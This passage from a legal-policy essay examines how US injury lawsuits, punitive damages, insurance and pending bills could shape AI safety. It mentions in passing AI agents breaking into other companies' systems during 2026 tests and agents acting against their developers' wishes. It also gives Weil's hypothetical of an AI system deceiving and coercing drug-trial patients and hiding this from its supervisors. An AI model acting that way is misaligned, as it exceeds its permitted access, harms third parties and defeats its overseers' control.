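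An appeals court could consider a self-harm case before any trial. In California, a company that loses an initial motion to dismiss can ask the Court of Appeal for early review, but the court refuses most such requests. The violence cases could reach an appeals court through a dismissal, which would be worse for plaintiffs. If the federal judge in Florida dismissed the claim in the Florida State University case in 2027, the widow who brought it could appeal immediately, and the Eleventh Circuit might rule in 2028. The first appellate precedent on a company's responsibility for a death involving its chatbot would then come from a case with weaker evidence of what the company knew than the Tumbler Ridge families say they have.

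State supreme courts will have final authority over most of these injury claims. Delaware has no intermediate appeals court, so an appeal in *Starbuck* would go straight to its Supreme Court, which could make defamation the first generative AI harm that a state supreme court rules on. In California, the K.G.M. appeal may settle some questions about addictive design before a chatbot case reaches that level.

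The lower half of the ranking is the least certain. If Judge Lin refuses to let the *Mobley* applicants sue together, their individual claims may be too small to pursue, and hiring could fall below intrusions by AI agents. A single expensive intrusion could also move that category up several places. California's attorney general could bring about the first ruling on catastrophic risk before a catastrophe occurs, by suing a developer under SB 53 for violating its own safety framework.

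## Would those precedents make AI safer?

A precedent makes AI safer if a developer's cheapest response to it reduces serious harm. Serious harm includes common injuries, rare disasters, and injuries to people who never used the product. Compensating a victim makes AI safer only if the prospect of paying changes what developers build or release.

Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in injury claims. Disclaimers would cost $1 million and defeat half the claims without preventing any injuries. Better testing would cost $22 million and prevent 80% of the injuries. If courts accept the disclaimers, the company will use them and skip the testing, because spending $22 million on it would save only another $20 million. If courts ignore disclaimers, the testing would save $40 million, so the company will pay for it. Google's argument that its disclaimers protect AI Overviews therefore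 matters beyond defamation.

Some of the most likely early precedents would do little for safety. A developer can comply with a ruling on training data by buying books, and with Illinois's biometric privacy law by collecting signed consent forms. The suits over suicide, violence and intrusions by AI agents could do more, because one way to avoid those claims is to prevent the injuries.

### How liability could improve design and testing

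A ruling that developers owe a duty of reasonable care would give them a reason to look for dangers before release. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed that duty as a comparison. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost (B) is lower than the probability of the injury it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

If $2 million of testing would remove a 10% chance of $50 million in injuries, a developer that skips it is careless. Foreseeable losses to bystanders count too. A company also cannot excuse itself by showing that its competitors skip the same precaution. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat company liable for lacking radios that few tugs then carried. That precedent is useful for the AI industry, which has few settled safety practices.

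Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks this duty is too weak. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. He says negligence requires only precautions that people already know about, while strict liability gives developers a reason to invent new ones. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence because it takes more account of benefits to other people. A developer earns only part of the value of a model that helps to cure a disease, so charging it for every harm could discourage useful products. Weil would reward such benefits with subsidies instead.

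Lawsuits also force companies to disclose what they know. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Platform Design in Policy and Industry* describes a study of the gap between what Snap and YouTube told the public about risks to minors and what emerged in American litigation. Discovery in an injury case could reveal that an AI developer had ignored its own safety tests, though a judge will usually limit discovery to dangers relevant to the claim.

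Insurers may also push developers to make AI safer. Once a few rulings show how much a type of injury costs, an insurer can charge less to a developer with good safeguards. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) reports that major insurers are already piloting cover for losses from chatbots' false statements. These losses are easy to price because they are frequent and fairly small, but insurers have no comparable record for an AI disaster.

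### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

Character.AI had already raised its app's age rating when Megan Garcia sued in October 2024. That week it announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline, a reminder after an hour of use, and changes to its models for minors. In December, days after families in Texas sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025 it went much further, saying it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

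OpenAI published a post about users in distress on 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued it. A week later it promised parental controls, which it released at the end of September. They let parents set quiet hours, turn off ChatGPT's memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of self-harm. In October OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 clinicians and that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations. It withdrew GPT-4o, the model in the lawsuits, from ChatGPT in February 2026.

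The timing suggests that the suits at least hastened these announcements. It is weaker evidence that the suits caused the work behind them, since OpenAI is unlikely to have designed parental controls in a week. OpenAI had already withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and added reminders to take breaks in early August, before the Raines sued. Both companies also faced pressure from governments. Forty-four attorneys general warned AI companies about children's safety the day before the Raines filed, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. The lawsuits probably contributed to some of that pressure, because Garcia and Adam's father testified to the Senate.

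No appeals court had ruled on a chatbot injury when the companies made these changes, so the threat of liability can change what companies do without a binding precedent. Nobody knows how many injuries the changes prevented. OpenAI's figures measure chatbot replies, not suicides, and most of the new features protect children who use the product rather than people a user might attack.

### A menu of court orders

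A judge or a settlement can also require changes directly. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, May 2026) is the most detailed guide to what those changes might be. It reviews nearly 100 earlier court orders and settlements, on subjects from opioids to police reform. Several of its authors work for Tech Justice Law, which wants courts to issue such orders in its chatbot cases.

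They argue that damages alone rarely change a company that can pay them out of its profits. They would start by banning features that contributed to the harm, or at least switching them off by default. Most people keep default settings, so a safe default protects far more users than an optional control. By default, chatbots would not imitate human beings when talking to minors. Courts could also limit what a chatbot remembers from one conversation to the next.

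Other recommendations concern how the company makes decisions. A senior official would be responsible for compliance, and an independent monitor could inspect internal records and interview employees. Staff bonuses could not reward the behaviour that caused the harm, just as opioid settlements stopped drug companies from tying staff pay to sales volume. The company would also have to exclude some users from design changes for at least a year and compare them with everyone else. Independent surveys would check its results.

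Chapman and colleagues leave out two common remedies. They think repeated requests for consent make users stop paying attention, and they found no evidence that staff training by itself improves design.

Their review of past orders can show what courts required but not whether it worked. They acknowledge that police monitors have had uneven results and that compliance reports often become formulaic. A year-long comparison of users could detect a common harm such as lost sleep but would almost certainly miss a rare disaster. For dangerous models, the most useful requirements are probably the monitor and the rule on bonuses, which could stop a company from rewarding staff for releasing a model before they finish testing it.

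### Why companies might study harm less

If a company memo warned of a danger before an accident, plaintiffs can use it as evidence of recklessness. Chapman and colleagues report that social media companies are cutting research on harm for this reason, and that lawyers in both the social media and tobacco industries have told researchers to avoid certain topics. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious problems with relying on lawsuits to govern AI. The public depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, and liability gives developers a reason not to look or not to disclose what they find. Anthropic published a detailed account of its models' intrusions into other companies' systems, but after a few large verdicts, its lawyers might advise against publishing another.

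A company can already be liable for dangers it should have known about, and failing to test can itself be careless. But a plaintiff will struggle to prove what a test would have found if nobody ran it. Ramakrishnan would let a case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model behaves much as a human criminal would, which would reduce the advantage a company gets from having no documents. A more direct solution is for a court order or a statute to require the research. Chapman and colleagues think attorneys general and regulators are better placed than private plaintiffs to supervise such an order for years.

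### Quiet settlements and cheap filters

Confidential settlements can hide what went wrong. When Character Technologies settled with Garcia, other developers learned that such a claim was worth settling, but they didn't learn which design choice the company's engineers thought had contributed to Sewell's death. The complaint and Judge Conway's ruling remain public, and attorneys general usually publish their settlements. A settlement can also require the company to pay for a public archive of its documents, as in Minnesota's tobacco case. But companies will often pay more for confidentiality, and a family might reasonably prefer privacy and a larger payment.

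Another danger is that developers will hide a problem instead of fixing it. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal, but he did not go ahead. By late 2024 ChatGPT was breaking off its answer whenever it was about to write his name. This prevented further false claims about Hood but did not protect other people from them.

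A hotline message can work the same way. It costs little to add, and a company can show a jury how often it appeared, even if the user ignored it every time. Chapman and colleagues would therefore require companies to prove that people who use a safety feature suffer less harm. Some filters would easily pass that test, because a model that reliably refuses to help design a pathogen is safer, whatever the developer's reason for adding the filter.

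### From chatbots to agents

A ruling like the one in *Garcia* would be of limited help to a hospital if an AI agent broke into its network, because the agent may have no human mannerisms and no user in distress. Product liability is an especially poor fit because, as Ramakrishnan points out, it focuses on consumers and may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The 2026 intrusions happened during tests, when the developers were not supplying the models to a customer.

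General legal principles may adapt better than rules written for one technology. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues this about the common law as a whole and warns that AI-specific statutes would become outdated and favour large companies. Negligence, the most general kind of injury claim, fits his argument well, but it usually excludes purely financial losses, which could defeat a claim over an intrusion. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty to cover financial and emotional harm when a model acts much like a human wrongdoer.

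### The cost to privacy

If courts hold that OpenAI should have warned the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, developers will have a reason to read more conversations and report more people. Most of those people will be harmless. If 100 of a service's 500 million users were planning an attack, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.01% of everyone else would produce 90 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones. People who fear a visit from the police may also stop telling a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts, and lose a chance to get help.

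Courts could limit this problem by imposing a duty to warn only after an employee has reviewed a conversation and found a serious threat, as the Tumbler Ridge families allege happened in their case. That rule would not require companies to search everyone's messages, but it might discourage them from having employees review conversations.

Age checks raise a similar problem, since a service may have to examine adults to identify children. Chapman and colleagues say that companies should collect as little data as possible, delete it after the check and never use it for anything else. They would also measure how often a system blocks adults and how often it admits children.

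### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Ordinary damages work badly for catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than it has. Consider a developer with $20 billion in assets and a model that has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion (0.2% × $1 trillion), but the company's expected liability is only $40 million (0.2% × $20 billion) because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest.

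A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $1 billion, so omitting it would be negligent under Hand's formula. But it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $20 million. A company that considered only its own costs would expect to save $80 million by omitting the safeguard, even if every court in the country agreed that doing so was negligent.

Most executives have reasons besides liability to avoid killing people, but those reasons don't depend on legal precedent. Liability also deters a company worth trillions, such as Alphabet, much more than a start-up with the same model. The gap between the harm a developer could cause and the damages it could pay is therefore widest for capable developers with few assets.

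### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it, since no company could pay for the catastrophe itself. In his example, an AI system recruits patients for a drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. It adds $2 billion in punitive damages for that risk, or $20 million for each patient, which the developer can still pay.

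At a 40% fee and a 25% chance of success, a $2 billion claim is worth an expected $200 million to the law firms, so they and their funders would search hard for near misses. The developer would also have a strong reason to settle before a jury could estimate the risk. The threat of a lawsuit could then improve safety without producing a precedent or a public explanation.

Existing law is a serious obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI accidents. Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could change that rule. But they could not change the constitutional limits. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation. In 2007, in a case brought by a smoker's widow against Philip Morris, the Court held that a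 jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil does have some support from a 1993 case, in which the Court upheld an award of more than 500 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss.

Estimating the risk would be just as difficult. If the jury put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.02%, the punitive damages would be $200 million, and at 2% they would be $20 billion. Nobody can reliably tell those risks apart today. Weil answers that a regulator must make the same judgment when it decides how strict to be, and must make it earlier, before an accident has revealed anything about the system. That is a good reply, though a regulator can sometimes require an obviously cheap precaution without settling on a probability.

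The proposal also depends on near misses happening. If the developer with $20 billion has a 10% chance of a near miss, a $2 billion award costs it $200 million on average. The safeguard that halves the risk would also halve the award, saving $100 million. Adding the $20 million saved in ordinary liability brings the total to $120 million, just enough to justify the safeguard's $100 million price. If the chance of a near miss is only 5%, the total saving is $70 million and the company will leave the safeguard out. For the company to pay the full $2 billion on average when the chance of a near miss is 10%, a jury would have to award $20 billion, which is all the company has.

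A company could defeat the proposal by installing a filter that prevented the small accidents but left the risk of catastrophe unchanged. A $50 million filter of this kind would save it $200 million in expected punitive damages, and the real safeguard would then save only $20 million. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that companies might respond this way. He would base the award largely on how closely the accident is connected to the catastrophic risk, so that companies pay the most for the accidents most worth preventing. To apply this rule, a jury would have to understand that connection better than researchers currently do.

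### Regulation, compulsory insurance and private certification

In an article for Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung treat injury law as one tool among several, useful mainly until regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan now argues that government or neutral experts urgently need the power to check developers' work before an accident. Weil replies that no regulator can write rules that would make very capable AI safe, because nobody knows how to do it. That objection is fair against a fixed list of safeguards, but less persuasive against a regulator that can test models and block a release.

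In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that lawsuits cannot pay for safety research that benefits every developer, and are of little use against governments, election interference, or foreign companies without local assets.

Weil would also require developers to buy more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover a model, or find enough capital to insure itself, could not release the model. A cautious outsider would therefore examine the risk in advance. But no insurer could pay $1 trillion. If insurance raised the money available in the earlier example from $20 billion to $50 billion, the $100 million safeguard would save only $50 million in expected liability, so the insurer would need other reasons to demand it. California also forbids insurance for punitive damages, so combining Weil's punitive damages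 with his required insurance there would take a change in the law.

The American nuclear industry must carry insurance, but a 1957 statute limits its total liability and leaves the public to bear much of the remaining risk. Weil rejects that arrangement for AI because developers would no longer bear the risk of the worst disasters. Tran examines pooled compensation funds, including those for vaccines and nuclear accidents, as models for AI disasters that cross borders. A fund would compensate victims more reliably than a bankrupt company could, but it would encourage safety only if riskier developers had to contribute more.

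*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt into oversight by government-licensed private certifiers. A developer that met its certifier's standards would be protected from injury claims over customers' misuse of its models. Certifiers could check research practices and security that no injured plaintiff could challenge, and could update their standards faster than a court. But because developers would choose their certifier, lenient certifiers might attract more of them. Ball includes safeguards against this and calls for government supervision of the certifiers. If that supervision failed, families like those in Tumbler Ridge would lose their claims and the discovery that comes with them.

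### Bills to create liability or remove it

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government bring product liability claims in federal court, according to Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. That would settle whether AI software is a product. The bill would also cover harm that occurred before it passed, which would help existing victims but cannot change how companies designed older models. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced in late August 2026.

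The agents' intrusions prompted a second group of proposals. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The White House has said it prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts doubt that current law covers agents that act against their developers' wishes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). If the experts are right, relying on existing law would leave some of the most worrying accidents without a remedy.

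The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining liability with regulation. It would set a minimum that states could exceed, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. On paper it does well on the safety test, because it covers bystanders and doesn't depend on someone being injured first. But in early December it was still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage.

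The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risks, is offering states two model bills. One, published in July (Future of Life Institute, 2026), would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, even if the AI model acted unexpectedly. The other would direct courts to consider human control, security and testing before release when deciding whether an AI model is defective. Strict liability would make catastrophe claims easier to win, but the developer could still go bankrupt before paying them.

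OpenAI has backed a very different bill in Illinois, SB 3444, which covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. A developer could escape liability if it had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, according to *AI liability Illinois bill could turn reports into immunity*. The bill would not make AI safer unless someone checked the reports, because a developer's cheapest response would be to publish them and do nothing else. The 1986 vaccine Act also limited injured people's claims, but it gave them a compensation fund in return.

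Federal preemption could remove state claims more broadly. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Whether such a ban also blocks injury suits would depend on its wording. The same kind of question divided the Supreme Court in *Cipollone*. In October Anthropic confirmed that it had shown legislators a draft bill that would override some state AI laws (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The company promised revisions after safety campaigners objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

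Support for preemption has since weakened. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main AI safety bills before Congress in December, including Trahan's revised proposal, would override stronger state laws. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The European Union has moved further on ordinary injuries. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for one after the agents' intrusions.
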